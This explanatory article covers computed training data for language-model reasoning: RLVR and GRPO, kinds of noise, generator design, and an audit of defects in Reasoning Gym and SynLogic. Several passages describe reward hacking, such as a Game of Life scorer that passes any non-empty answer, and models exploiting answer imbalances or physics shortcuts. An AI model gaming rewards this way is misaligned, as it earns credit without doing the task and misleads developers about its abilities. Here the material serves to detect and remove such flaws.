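# Computed Training Data for Language-Model Reasoning: Clean Answers and Realistic Noise

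## Computed, model-written and human-written data, and the kinds of noise

Computed training data are reasoning problems whose answers a computer program produces or checks. The program may be an algebra system, a theorem prover, a search algorithm or a simulator. Developers use these problems to train large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, in arithmetic, logic, programming and other multi-step work. Researchers also call the data procedural, symbolic or rule-generated. The data are cheap and practically unlimited, and most of the answers are right. But the problems that people bring to a model contain loose wording, irrelevant detail, gaps and mistakes, and a program that writes tidy problems leaves most of these out. Researchers disagree about how much that matters, partly because "synthetic data" and "noise" each have several meanings.

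A small word problem shows how they differ. Ben has 4 coins. Ana has three more than twice as many as Ben. Cy has five fewer than Ana. How many coins does Cy have? Ana has 2 × 4 + 3 = 11, so Cy has 11 − 5 = 6.

### Where the data enter training

A language model learns in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining ran for up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly text from the web and scientific PDFs. A shorter stage, midtraining, followed with 100 billion tokens chosen to improve the models' mathematics, code and question answering. For the larger of the two models, these stages and a brief one on long documents took about 47 of the 56 days of training.

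In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model still predicts the next token, but on selected examples that each pair a question with an answer or a worked solution. The intermediate steps of a worked solution are its reasoning trace. For the coin problem, a developer might supply "Ana has 11 coins, so Cy has 6", and training makes that text more probable after the question. If the text contains an error, training makes the error more probable too.

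In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the developer supplies a problem and a way to check the answer, but no worked solution. The model writes its own attempts, a program called a verifier checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name. Earlier reinforcement learning for language models relied on a second model trained to score responses. RLVR replaces that model with a function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. The most familiar check compares the answer with a reference answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) lists two more: running a program against tests and testing whether a response obeys a formal constraint.

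*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, brought the method wide attention. DeepSeek rewarded the first-stage model only for correct final answers and correct layout, and put no constraint on the reasoning itself. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

### From a reference answer to a change in the model

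The usual algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model attempts the same question several times (16 times in the case of *DeepSeek-R1*), and the verifier gives each attempt a reward, here 1 or 0. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each attempt:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. The group mean serves as the baseline, so developers do not need to train a separate model to estimate how well the attempts should have gone. Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage.

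Suppose the model tries the coin problem eight times and two attempts end in 6. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. The two correct attempts get (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and the six others get (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. Mroueh derives that, in general, if a share p of attempts is correct, the correct ones get √((1−p)/p) and the wrong ones get −√(p/(1−p)). A rare success therefore gets a large positive value, and a rare failure gets a large negative one. For example, if seven of eight attempts are correct, the wrong one gets −2.65.

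If all eight attempts receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, notes that such groups are common even when the verifier is correct. It also describes Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division by the standard deviation and would give advantages of +0.75 and −0.25 in the example.

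The formula contains only rewards, so the problem text, the quality of the steps and the true answer affect the update only through the verifier's output. This is why errors in reference answers and in verifiers get so much attention in this literature.

### Who writes the problem and who supplies the answer

Human-written data include textbook exercises, competition questions and datasets that paid annotators have labeled. They are the closest of the three kinds to what people ask, but they are expensive and, by the standards of model training, scarce. They also contain errors. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, drew 600 random items from the training set of BIRD, a collection of English questions paired with database queries. One author proposed corrections and a second checked them, and they corrected 372 items, or 62%.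 BIRD is probably an extreme case, since earlier audits had already singled it out as error-prone. Gupta and Joshi give lower error rates for other well-known datasets: about 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a set of judgments on steps in mathematical solutions.

In model-written data, a language model writes the problems, the solutions or both. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to make such data. A model can rewrite existing problems to make them harder or more varied. It can also write many solutions to a problem with a known answer, after which a program discards those that reach a different answer. For code, the program can run each solution against tests. This filtering makes the final answers more reliable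 but gives little evidence that the steps leading to them are correct.

Computed data are made without a language model. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Kabra, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which templates, grammars and logic programs produce the questions and their answers. An ordinary computer can do this for free, whereas model-written data cost money and can contain invented facts. For the coin problem, a generator (a program that samples new problems) would pick a number n for Ben, fill in three names, and compute 2n + 3 − 5.

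The boundaries between these kinds of data are not sharp, and authors draw them differently. Zhang and colleagues list ProofWriter, a set of logic problems whose answers follow from formal rules, as written by language models. By the definition above, it is computed data.

Some data is both model-written and computed, because a language model writes the problem and code computes the answer. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from an existing problem, such as one in which Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob. The model writes a template with blanks for names and numbers, a generator that fills the blanks with valid values, and a program that returns n − k for any n apples and k given away. It can also alter the task, say by having Alice buy m more apples, and write a new program that returns n − k + m. Once these are written, code can produce new problems without a language model.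 Processing the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school word problems, cost about $100.

### Four kinds of noise

**Label noise** is a wrong reference answer. Suppose the dataset lists 7 for the coin problem, whose correct answer is 6. Under SFT the model learns to write 7. Under RLVR the effect depends on whether any of the model's eight attempts ends in 7. If none does, all rewards are zero and the problem has no effect. If one does, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, including the two that ended in 6.

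**Verifier error** is a wrong judgment made against a correct reference. For example, if the reference is 6 and an attempt ends in "six", a verifier that compares characters rejects the attempt, which is a false negative. If the only other correct attempt ends in "6", the numbers are again +2.65 for "6" and −0.38 for "six", even though the two answers are the same. A false positive occurs when the verifier accepts a wrong answer.

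Widely used checkers make both errors, rejecting correct answers and accepting wrong ones. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning and fed them to four common mathematics checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one checker, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures, and a period after a correct expression could be enough for rejection. Another checker tolerated a relative error of one part in 10,000, so once the reference answer reached 10,000, it accepted every answer that was off by one, such as 10,001 for 10,000.

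Xin's percentages come from manufactured rewrites. Models produce some variants more often than others, so these percentages are not the share of real answers that a checker would misjudge. *TinyV* (2025) examined real model answers to problems from Big-Math-RL-Verified, a dataset of over 250,000 problems, and traced most false negatives to differences in language, format and notation. Gupta and Joshi put false negatives at 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers. Using a language model as the verifier helps with differences in format. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found such verifiers more accurate on fixed sets of answers, but prone during training to wrongly accept certain patterns of text as correct.

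Zhu and Kang distinguish label noise from verifier error, partly because they regard verifier error as often fixable through engineering and label noise as a persistent bottleneck. The distinction can be unclear when a mathematical problem has several valid answers but its reference lists only one, as was the case for 9% of the items in one dataset they re-examined. One can fault either the incomplete reference or the verifier that treats it as complete.

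**Trace noise** is noise in the reasoning steps. For example, the solution "Twice 4 is 8. Ana has 8 + 3 = 12. Cy has 11 − 5 = 6." has a wrong middle step, although the question is sound and the final answer is right. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) distinguishes inaccurate steps from irrelevant ones, which are true but useless, such as a remark that 11 is a prime number. The paper studies worked examples in a model's prompt, but the distinction also applies to training data.

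SFT trains the model directly on the faulty line. In RLVR the developer provides no trace, but the model can write the same line itself, and if its attempt ends in 6, the whole attempt, including the faulty line, gets +1.73. Gupta and Joshi point out that this is a false positive if the designer wants the reward to track valid reasoning, but the verifier is correct if the designer wants it to track correct final answers.

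**Input noise** is in the problem text. If the sentence "Ana keeps her coins in a tin with 9 buttons" is added, the answer is still 6, but the model has to ignore the 9. If the original problem is changed so that Ana has "about twice as many" coins as Ben, it no longer has a single exact answer. Cy has roughly 3 coins, and a sensible reply would give that as an estimate or ask for the exact figure. Deleting the sentence about Ben leaves even less information.

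Input noise need not involve any error in the training signal. A problem that includes the buttons and has a reference answer of 6 is correct data. But changing the text without updating the reference can add label noise, as happens if the "about twice as many" version still lists 6. A verifier that compares two numbers also has no good way to credit a response that asks for the missing figure.

### Verifiable, correct and realistic

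Kabra and colleagues call rule-generated problems "fully verifiable by construction". This is an advantage, but "verifiable" means only that a check exists. For the data to be correct, the program must also compute what the text asks. For example, a template might read "Ana has twice as many coins as Ben plus three". If Ben has 4 coins, the program computes 2 × 4 + 3 = 11, but a reader could as reasonably double the sum of Ben's coins and three, which gives 14. Rerunning the program would not reveal the ambiguity, because it computes 11 every time.

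Cheng and colleagues measured how often this happens when a language model writes the programs. Experts with doctorates in technical subjects solved the generated problems without seeing the code. On the first pass, they accepted 1,733 (75%) of the 2,299 problems that the model had altered to make them harder. The faults included templates that could be read two ways and answer programs that mishandled boundary cases. Repairs brought the usable total to 2,187. When the model had only varied the numbers and wording of competition problems, the experts accepted all 220 items they audited. The acceptance rate was probably higher because these variations had to reproduce the original problem's known answer, whereas the harder problems had no known answer to reproduce.

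Lean is a programming language in which a small trusted program, the kernel, checks mathematical proofs. Gupta and Joshi note that the kernel certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but does not check whether that statement expresses the problem its author had in mind.

A dataset can pass all these tests and still look nothing like the problems a model will be used on. This is a difference in distribution, not noise. Kabra and colleagues compare a question from the computed dataset PhantomWiki with one from the human-written HotpotQA. The PhantomWiki question asks for the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching, in a fictional world described in templated articles. The HotpotQA question asks which towns besides Yodobashi merged into the ward that gave a Japanese electronics chain its name. The first may be free of errors, but it contains none of the second's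 real-world knowledge and little of its grammatical complexity. BIRD, by contrast, has realistic questions, but more than half of those that Zhu and Kang sampled have wrong answers.

The two defects need different fixes. Ten thousand copies of the coin problem with new names and numbers could all be correct, but checking them again would not add any questions about prices, dates or fractions. Adding buttons to Ana's tin would make the problems a little more like ordinary ones without making any answer wrong.

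## How a program generates problems with known answers

A program that generates the coin problem has to pick the numbers, write the sentences and compute the answer. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) call such a program a verifiable environment and define it by three parts: a template that holds the text with blanks, a generator that samples values for the blanks, and a verifier that scores the model's output. One environment covers a whole family of problems, such as sorting lists or solving Sudokus. The team wrote 400 environments by hand.

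*Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) distinguishes between the hidden state and the text that a generator produces for each problem. The hidden state is the structured data from which the program computes the answer. For the coin problem, it could be the number 4 and the two relations between the children's coins. The model sees only the text, so a careful reader must be able to work out the program's answer from the text alone.

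### Ways to obtain the answer

The simplest method is to sample the quantities and calculate the answer from them, as in the coin problem. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) gives a harder example. Its program fills a square grid with random digits and asks for the route with the smallest total from the top left corner to the bottom right, moving only right or down. One grid has the rows 2 7 3 1, 5 1 8 4, 3 6 2 9 and 1 4 7 2. The program works out the smallest total for reaching each cell from the totals for the cells above and to the left, a technique called dynamic programming. The answer is 24, by going down the left edge and then along the bottom. Always stepping to the neighbor with the smaller digit gives 25, so a model that takes this obvious route gets the problem wrong.

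Forward calculation needs an algorithm that can solve the problem, and sometimes there is none. In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, Lample and Charton (2019) sampled random functions, used the algebra system SymPy to integrate them, and discarded those it could not integrate. Some functions, such as exp(x²), have no antiderivative made of ordinary functions. SymPy also fails on many that do have one, and it solved only 30% of a test set in which every problem had a known answer. Data made this way include only problems the solver can solve.

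The alternative is to choose the answer first and work backward to the question. For example, a program can choose F(x) = x² sin x and differentiate it to get 2x sin x + x² cos x. The problem is then to find an antiderivative of that expression. The program never has to integrate anything. It checks a response by differentiating it and comparing the result with the expression in the question, so x² sin x + 7 correctly passes. Lample and Charton made differential equations the same way. They started from a solution such as y = x log(c/x), solved it for the constant c, and differentiated to eliminate c, which left xy′ − y + x = 0.

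Every backward pair is mathematically correct, but the method affects which problems appear. Differentiation tends to make expressions longer, so Lample and Charton's backward problems were longer than their answers, averaging 70 tokens to the answers' 21. Their forward problems averaged 19 tokens and the answers 50. They trained one model on each kind and counted a problem as solved if any of 50 candidate answers was right. The backward-trained model solved 99.7% of new backward problems but only 27.5% of forward ones. The forward-trained model solved 96.2% of forward problems and 17.2% of backward ones.

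They narrowed the gap with integration by parts. If F and G are random functions with derivatives f and g, then

∫Fg = FG − ∫fG

so whenever the integral of fG is already in the collection, the program gets the integral of Fg without a solver. This produces simple-looking problems such as x¹⁰ sin x, which backward generation almost never reaches. Adding such problems to the backward data raised accuracy on the forward test from 27.5% to 56.1%, and adding forward data as well raised it to 94.3%.

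Other tasks are much easier to check than to solve. To make a Sudoku puzzle, Zeng and colleagues start from a completed grid, swap rows and columns in ways that keep it valid, relabel the digits and blank out some cells. A puzzle with many blanks can have several solutions, so the verifier tests the response against the Sudoku rules rather than the original grid. In another of their environments, the model must find a Hamiltonian path, a route through a network that visits every point exactly once. The generator puts the points in a random order, links each to the next, and adds random links that hide the route. No known algorithm finds such routes quickly in every large network, but a program can check a proposed route almost instantly, so the generator can produce problems that its programmers could not solve.

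For some questions, the program calls a specialized solver. *Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2026) describes a library of generators that relies on theorem provers for logic, a planning engine for planning problems and SymPy for equations. The later version, described in *REASONING CORE* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026), has 50 generators. In one task, a prover determines whether a statement follows from a set of premises, contradicts them or does neither. The prover also checks that the premises are consistent, since anything follows from contradictory premises. In another task, the program removes a line from a Lean proof, tries each candidate line in the gap, and keeps the problem only if exactly one candidate compiles. Solvers can time out or behave differently between versions, so the library records a failed check separately from a wrong answer.

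A physics simulator can do the same for mechanics. In *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026), Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues assemble random scenes from components such as blocks, pulleys and slopes, run them in the simulator MuJoCo, and record velocities, forces and other quantities over time. Templates turn the recordings into three types of question. A numeric question asks for a block's velocity after 3 seconds. A reverse question gives that velocity and asks for the block's mass. A symbolic question replaces all numbers with letters and asks for a formula.

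Simulated answers are less certain than those from the other methods. A simulator advances in small numerical steps, so its results are approximate, and the verifier accepts any answer within 5% of the recorded value. It therefore also accepts a solution that ignores an effect smaller than 5%. A block may also hit a pulley or slide off its slope, which the question does not mention. To catch such events, the program scans each recording with a sliding window and cuts the recording off where an acceleration is five or more standard deviations from the window's average.

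A program can join existing environments into new ones. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) connects two environments when the output of one has the type that the other takes as input. For example, if one reverses a list and the other adds up a list's first three numbers, the chain reverses and then adds. Each environment gives a single definite output, so the chain does too. A chain can still fail when the types match, for instance if a program divides by the first number in a list and that number is 0. Xiang and colleagues therefore run every chain and drop those that crash, time out or return something malformed.

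Language models can also write the environments. He and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100 topic keywords and requested eight environments for each. After the model had reviewed and revised the code and the developers had tested the difficulty settings, 418 environments remained. Zeng and colleagues also tried this but went back to writing environments by hand. They found it hard to keep the templates unambiguous and the generated problems valid and varied, and to write verifiers that could handle any answer a model might give.

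### Variety and difficulty

A generator that changes only names and numbers can produce any number of problems, but only of a few kinds. Lacombe and colleagues object to planning data built on one fixed setting, such as Blocksworld, where the task is always to restack blocks. Their generator also creates the setting, including the possible actions, the conditions each action requires and the changes it makes. For mechanics problems, Prabhudesai and colleagues vary only the features that alter the reasoning. A heavier block changes how a pulley system moves, but a longer string usually does not.

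Even random sampling can produce some kinds of formula more often than others. A formula can be drawn as a tree, with operations at the branching points and numbers or variables at the ends. Lample and Charton note that simple sampling procedures produce deep, narrow trees more often than broad ones, and they devised an algorithm that makes all trees of the same size equally likely. *The Liouville Generator for Producing Integrable Expressions* (2024) reports that all three of Lample and Charton's methods still produce many similar problems. A large dataset may therefore have little variety, and a test set drawn from the same generator may contain near-copies of training problems.

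Difficulty is usually a number that the developer can set. In Zeng and colleagues' sorting environment, a list at level d has roughly 3 × 1.1^d numbers, which is 3 at level 0 and about 20 at level 20. They design each scale so that an easier problem is contained in a harder one. For example, anyone who can sort eleven numbers can sort ten by adding a number smaller than the rest, sorting the list, and removing that number.

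A higher setting does not always make problems harder for a model, so He and colleagues had Claude attempt problems at five levels and kept an environment only if accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount as the level rose. *SynLogic* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 35 kinds of logic puzzle, used models to set the limits of its difficulty range. The upper limit was the hardest setting at which DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's o3-mini solved a problem at least once in ten attempts. At the lower limit, ordinary chat models succeeded on some attempts but no more than half.

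Limits like these suit a model at one stage of its training. As it improves, more and more problems become ones that it always solves, and under GRPO these contribute nothing. Zeng and colleagues' answer is adaptive difficulty, which works as follows for each environment:

1. Training starts at level 0.
2. The program draws each new problem from a range of levels and records the model's accuracy at the highest one.
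3. Once there are enough attempts at that level (eight times the number of attempts per problem), the program checks the accuracy. If it is at least 90%, the highest level goes up by one.
4. The count starts again. The range never spans more than four levels, so when the top reaches level 4, level 0 drops out.

With 16 attempts per problem, the first check comes after at least 128 attempts at the top level. If there are exactly 128, at least 116 must be correct for the level to rise.

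Zeng and colleagues compared this rule with fixed ranges on sorting and multiplication. When the fixed range was too easy, the share of problems with mixed results eventually fell to zero and learning stopped. When it was very wide, most problems were unsuitable for the model at any given time. A developer could tune the range by hand for one environment, but doing so for hundreds would be impractical. After 400 training steps on 256 environments, the highest level reached in each environment ranged from 0 to 12.

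### Wording, uniqueness and scoring

Rendering turns the hidden state into text. A template is predictable, and a developer can inspect it once for all the problems that use it, but those problems all sound alike. A language model can vary the wording more, but it might change the problem.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured that risk in *Neuro-Symbolic Data Generation for Math Reasoning*. They translated an existing problem into equations, altered the equations and had a solver find the new answer. For example, one problem described a sandbox with a perimeter of 30 feet and a length twice its width. They changed the length to 12 feet more than twice the width, and the solver found a width of 1 foot. GPT-4 then wrote the altered equations up as a word problem. To test the wording, they had GPT-4 solve the word problem and compared its answer with the solver's.

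With a basic prompt, the answers agreed on 75.6% of a sample of 1,000 problems, but on only 41.6% when the program had altered the equations first. Better prompting raised agreement to 97.1% for problems written in a plain, mathematical style, but only 90.5% for problems written as little stories, which read more naturally. These figures understate the quality of the wording, since GPT-4 can fail on a well-written problem.

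A problem can also pass a solver's check even though its story makes no sense. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a rectangle has a perimeter of 30 and a length 14 more than twice its width, and "due to a mistake in measurement", the actual perimeter is 4 less than twice the sum of the sides. The solver's answer, a width of 1, satisfies the equations. But the length is then 16 and the perimeter is 34 rather than 30, so no rectangle fits the description.

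A problem's text may also allow several answers. Many rules fit the sequence 1, 2, 4, so Sileo and colleagues' generator lists the possible rules of a certain form and keeps a sequence only if the simplest rule that fits is unique. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* uses only tasks whose hidden state determines a single answer. For Sudoku, Zeng and colleagues instead allow several answers and write a verifier that accepts them all.

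The choice depends partly on the training method. SFT needs one text to imitate. If two routes through a network are equally short and the training data sometimes show one and sometimes the other, the model learns to start down either, although each start requires a different continuation. Sileo and colleagues therefore fix a canonical answer wherever they can, for instance by listing the members of a set in alphabetical order. For RLVR, the verifier should accept every correct answer, whatever its form. Their scorers use semantic scoring, which means they check an answer's meaning instead of comparing its characters with a reference. They ignore the order of a set, carry out a proposed plan to see whether it reaches the goal, and compile a proposed proof.

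Verifiers can also give partial credit. In Zeng and colleagues' sorting environment, a response with x of N numbers in the right place scores (x/N)¹⁰. Nine out of ten therefore scores about 0.35, compared with 1 for a perfect list.

### Removing shortcuts

A problem with a correct, unique answer can still be poor training material if a model can reach the answer without the intended reasoning. Suppose a small block rests on a wedge that is also free to move. The full solution treats the two as separate bodies that push on each other. For some questions, though, a model gets the same number by treating them as one heavy object, and RLVR then rewards that shortcut.

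Prabhudesai and colleagues filter out questions that do not depend on the whole scene. Their program deletes one component at a time and reruns the simulation. It also runs versions in which a rigid connection replaces a joint. If the answer to a question stays the same in any of these versions, the program discards the question, which removes about 15% of them. The filter appears to matter a good deal. A small model trained on the filtered questions gained about 7.5 percentage points on 77 Physics Olympiad problems, compared with 1.5 points without the filter.

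Deleting parts is practical because the simulator can recompute the answer each time. With human-written problems, someone would have to solve every reduced version.

A model can find another shortcut when some answers are more common than others. If 80% of the statements in a logic task are true, it can earn most of the reward by always answering "true". Lacombe and colleagues cap how often each answer may appear in a batch. Sileo and colleagues also recommend testing whether a simple predictor can beat chance by a wide margin using only surface features, such as the length of the prompt or the words in it. If it can, the developer should remove the cue or drop the task.

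### Testing "correct by construction"

Developers often assume that computed data is correct by construction, meaning that the way a program makes a problem guarantees the answer. In August 2026, Sileo and colleagues published an audit that tested this assumption on Reasoning Gym, an open library of 105 task generators, and on SynLogic.

The team had developed the method on their own library. GPT-5.5, and later GPT-5.6, reviewed the source code, the generated problems, the reference answers and the scorers. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also attempted sample problems at the two lowest difficulty levels, where a failure more likely means a faulty problem than a weak model. Whenever it did not get full marks, a stronger Claude model examined the case, and then a person did. The team never took a model's verdict as proof. They reproduced each confirmed fault by hand, reduced it to a minimal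 example and wrote a test to detect it in future.

The audit confirmed material defects in 13 of the 105 Reasoning Gym tasks and in nine SynLogic generators. Sileo and colleagues counted only defects that occur under the default settings. The table groups all 22 by the step that went wrong, though a few could fit in more than one row.

| Step | What goes wrong | Reasoning Gym | SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
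| Generation | The program builds an impossible or contradictory problem | Sibling puzzles, simple geometry | Star placement, Futoshiki, Calcudoku |
| Rendering | The text omits or misstates something behind the answer | Calendar arithmetic, powers | Object properties, word-sorting mistakes |
| Target | The program computes a wrong or incomplete answer | Mahjong, syllogisms, family relationships, time intervals, rectangle counting | Minesweeper, custom operations, Boolean expressions, scheduling |
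| Scoring | The verifier misjudges responses | Game of Life, integration, box moving, Go captures | None |

The clearest example of a faulty generator is SynLogic's program for Futoshiki, a puzzle with "less than" and "greater than" signs between some cells of a number grid. The program fills in a valid grid and then chooses each sign at random, regardless of the numbers on either side. With the default four signs, the stored solution satisfies all of them in only one puzzle in 16.

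SynLogic's star placement puzzle is wrong every time at its default size. The rules forbid stars from touching, even diagonally, but the fixed solution in the code has two stars that touch diagonally. Liu and colleagues write that all generated instances go through automated checks for correctness and solvability. SynLogic has a function that checks star placements, but the code for the default size returns the fixed solution without calling the function.

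In the rendering failures, the program solves one problem and prints another. Reasoning Gym's task on powers prints negative bases without parentheses, so a problem may read −2², which by convention equals −4, while the stored answer is 4, the value of (−2)². In SynLogic's object task, the program replaces some objects and prints only the size and material of the new ones. The question is then about their color or smell, which the program has assigned but not printed.

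A program can produce wrong target answers through errors in its logic, arithmetic or facts. Reasoning Gym's syllogism checker leaves out one of the rules of valid inference, so it would accept "All cats are animals, all dogs are animals, therefore all cats are dogs". SynLogic evaluates repeated powers from left to right, which makes 2^3^2 equal 64 instead of the conventional 512. Its Boolean task treats it as true that the Great Wall of China is visible from space. The Minesweeper prompt asks for every cell that must contain a mine, but the program applies only the simplest rule of deduction and can miss some. A model that correctly identified the missing mines would then lose the reward.

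The most complete scoring failure is in a task about the Game of Life, a simulation of cells on a grid. The reference is "True" or "False", and the scorer converts both the reference and the response into Python's logical values. Python treats any non-empty text as true, including the word "False", so every non-empty response gets full marks. A bug like this allows reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the task. A review cited by Gupta and Joshi presents RLVR as effectively ending reward hacking, on the grounds that a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker, but that argument does not cover the ordinary scoring code around them.

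In one branch of Reasoning Gym's integration task, SymPy may fail to integrate the function and return an expression that still contains the integral sign. Differentiating that expression gives back the original function, so the "answer" passes the check that makes backward generation attractive. A verifier that works by differentiation also has to reject responses that just restate the question.

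Sileo and colleagues did not count tasks that store one valid answer when others might exist. They list ten such generators in SynLogic and six in Reasoning Gym. SynLogic's verifiers can generally accept other valid answers, so storing only one is a problem mainly for SFT. Reasoning Gym's scorers reject them, so RLVR can penalize correct responses on these six tasks, even though they are not among the 13.

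The auditors say that their audit does not rank the libraries. They had corrected Reasoning Core repeatedly during development but examined the other two libraries after release, and their review was neither independent nor blinded. Their early reviews had also found subtle faults in their own tasks. Lacombe and colleagues had already warned that a small fraction of Reasoning Core's problems might still contain errors.

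The audit found faults in 13 of 105 tasks, but the share of wrong problems may not be 12%, because some faults affect every problem in a task and others only a few. The Game of Life scorer is always faulty, while the calendar task goes wrong only when a period runs into the next year. The audit does refute the general claim that generated problems are correct by construction. In most of the faulty tasks, the program ran as written, but its calculation, the problem text and the scorer did not match. These faults recur whenever the same conditions do, so generating more problems does not reduce the share that are wrong.

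Developers of large models use both collections. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on one of its models, lists Reasoning Gym among the training environments. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), from Prime Intellect, describes training on 11,600 logic problems adapted, along with their verifiers, from SynLogic. These problems include Boolean expressions and Minesweeper, two of the tasks with defects. The faults may not have affected either model, since the developers may have used different versions of the code. Prime Intellect also filtered the problems by how often a smaller model solved them, which could have removed some of the faulty ones.

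Automated tests can catch some of these errors. Every generator in Reasoning Core now has a routine that checks that the stored answer gets full marks and that unrelated answers do not all pass. The second check would have exposed the faulty Game of Life scorer, but not the missing rule in the syllogism task, where the stored answer and the scorer agree but are both wrong.

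## Three views of what reasoning data should be

How much effort to spend on a faulty generator depends on what a model gains from exact problems. Some researchers would train mainly on clean computed data because it separates reasoning from knowledge and comes with exact answers. Others prefer problems like those people bring to a model, even when the answers are harder to check. A third group thinks exactness matters less than people usually assume, either because training mostly draws out abilities a model already has or because models learn mainly from the form of a reasoning trace. Many researchers accept parts of more than one view, and several developers of open models mix the kinds of data.

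### The case for clean computed data

A deduction can be valid even when a premise is false. From "the Earth revolves around the sun" and "if the Earth revolves around the sun, it does not have seasons", it follows that the Earth does not have seasons. *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2023) starts from this point. Validity depends on the form of the statements, not their content, so a model could learn to reason separately from learning facts. Invented facts may even work better for this, because the model cannot rely on facts it has already learned.

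Some researchers consider ordinary text a poor source of logic because people seldom spell out, for instance, that "A or B" does not imply A. Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, add that online debates are full of fallacies. They also argue that training examples should fill the same logical form with arbitrary content. If every example of a rule is about Alice being kind and Bob being smart, nothing in the examples indicates that the rule holds for other subjects. People tend to assume the simpler, general rule, but a language model may not.

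Another premise is that exact answers give an exact training signal. *TRON* (2026), which describes 520 generators with verifiers for visual reasoning, calls their rewards "noise-free", although the audit of Reasoning Gym and SynLogic suggests treating noise-free rewards as a goal. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the software company JetBrains, makes the practical argument that if no second model scores the answers, a scoring model's errors can't overwhelm the signal.

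The remaining premise concerns the supply of problems. Zeng and colleagues argue that models gain less and less from a fixed set of problems, and that new problems with known answers are expensive. By their account, the mathematics dataset DeepMath-103K took about $138,000 and 127,000 GPU hours to build. A generator can supply new problems cheaply and adjust the difficulty to suit the model. They also hope to train models on tasks that are easy to check but that people cannot easily solve. Kabra and colleagues value novelty too. They generate questions about fictional people, so the model cannot have seen the answers in pretraining.

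Zeng and colleagues address the objection that nobody needs a language model to sort a list. They compare the task to multiplication, which pupils learn to do by hand even though a calculator is faster and more reliable. On this view, the sorted list is only a way to check whether the model carried out the reasoning.

### From integrals to geometry proofs

This approach had an early success in symbolic integration. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (2026) credits Lample and Charton with the first direct use of transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, for symbolic computation. On 500 integrals made by backward generation, their model's best answer was right 98.4% of the time. Mathematica, a commercial algebra system, solved 84.0% when given 30 seconds for each. On second-order differential equations, the model's best answer was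 right 40.8% of the time, compared with 61.6% for Mathematica. When the model could give 50 candidate answers for a program to check, its score rose to 81.0%.

The integration test favored the model because it had trained on problems from the same generator. The survey points out that the scores also count both timeouts and wrong answers as failures, although only the transformer should produce wrong answers. In a 2019 critique quoted in *A Neuro-Symbolic Method for Solving Differential and Functional Equations* (2020), Ernest Davis likened the model to "the worst possible student in a calculus class". That judgment may be too harsh, since a model trained only on integrals that SymPy had solved could integrate some functions that SymPy could not.

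In 2023, Morishita and colleagues applied the idea to sentences with a corpus called Formal Logic Deduction (FLD). FLD replaces the few hand-picked rules of earlier corpora with the axioms of first-order predicate logic, a small set of basic rules from which every other valid rule can be derived, as Kurt Gödel proved. The program builds a random proof, puts it into English with templates and random words, and mixes in irrelevant facts. One fact might be that if an earthquake occurs, the year ends. The model must write a proof and label a hypothesis as proved, disproved or unknown. To make an unknown case, the program deletes facts that the proof needs.

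With ten worked examples in its prompt, GPT-4 chose the right label for 52.4% of the problems, compared with 33.3% for guessing. It got both the label and the proof right for only 12.8%. T5, an older and much smaller model that the team trained on 30,000 FLD problems, chose the right label for 91.6% and got both right for 75.8%. Morishita and colleagues conclude that language models need separate training in logic, but T5's training on this problem format must explain part of the gap.

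EntailmentBank is a set of proofs written by people. Training T5 on FLD before training it on EntailmentBank raised its share of fully correct proofs from 36.8% to 39.2% on the easiest EntailmentBank task and from 6.2% to 8.3% on the hardest. Training first on RuleTaker, an older corpus with only two rules, worked just as well, with 39.4% and 8.2%. FLD's axioms therefore brought no measurable advantage on human-written proofs.

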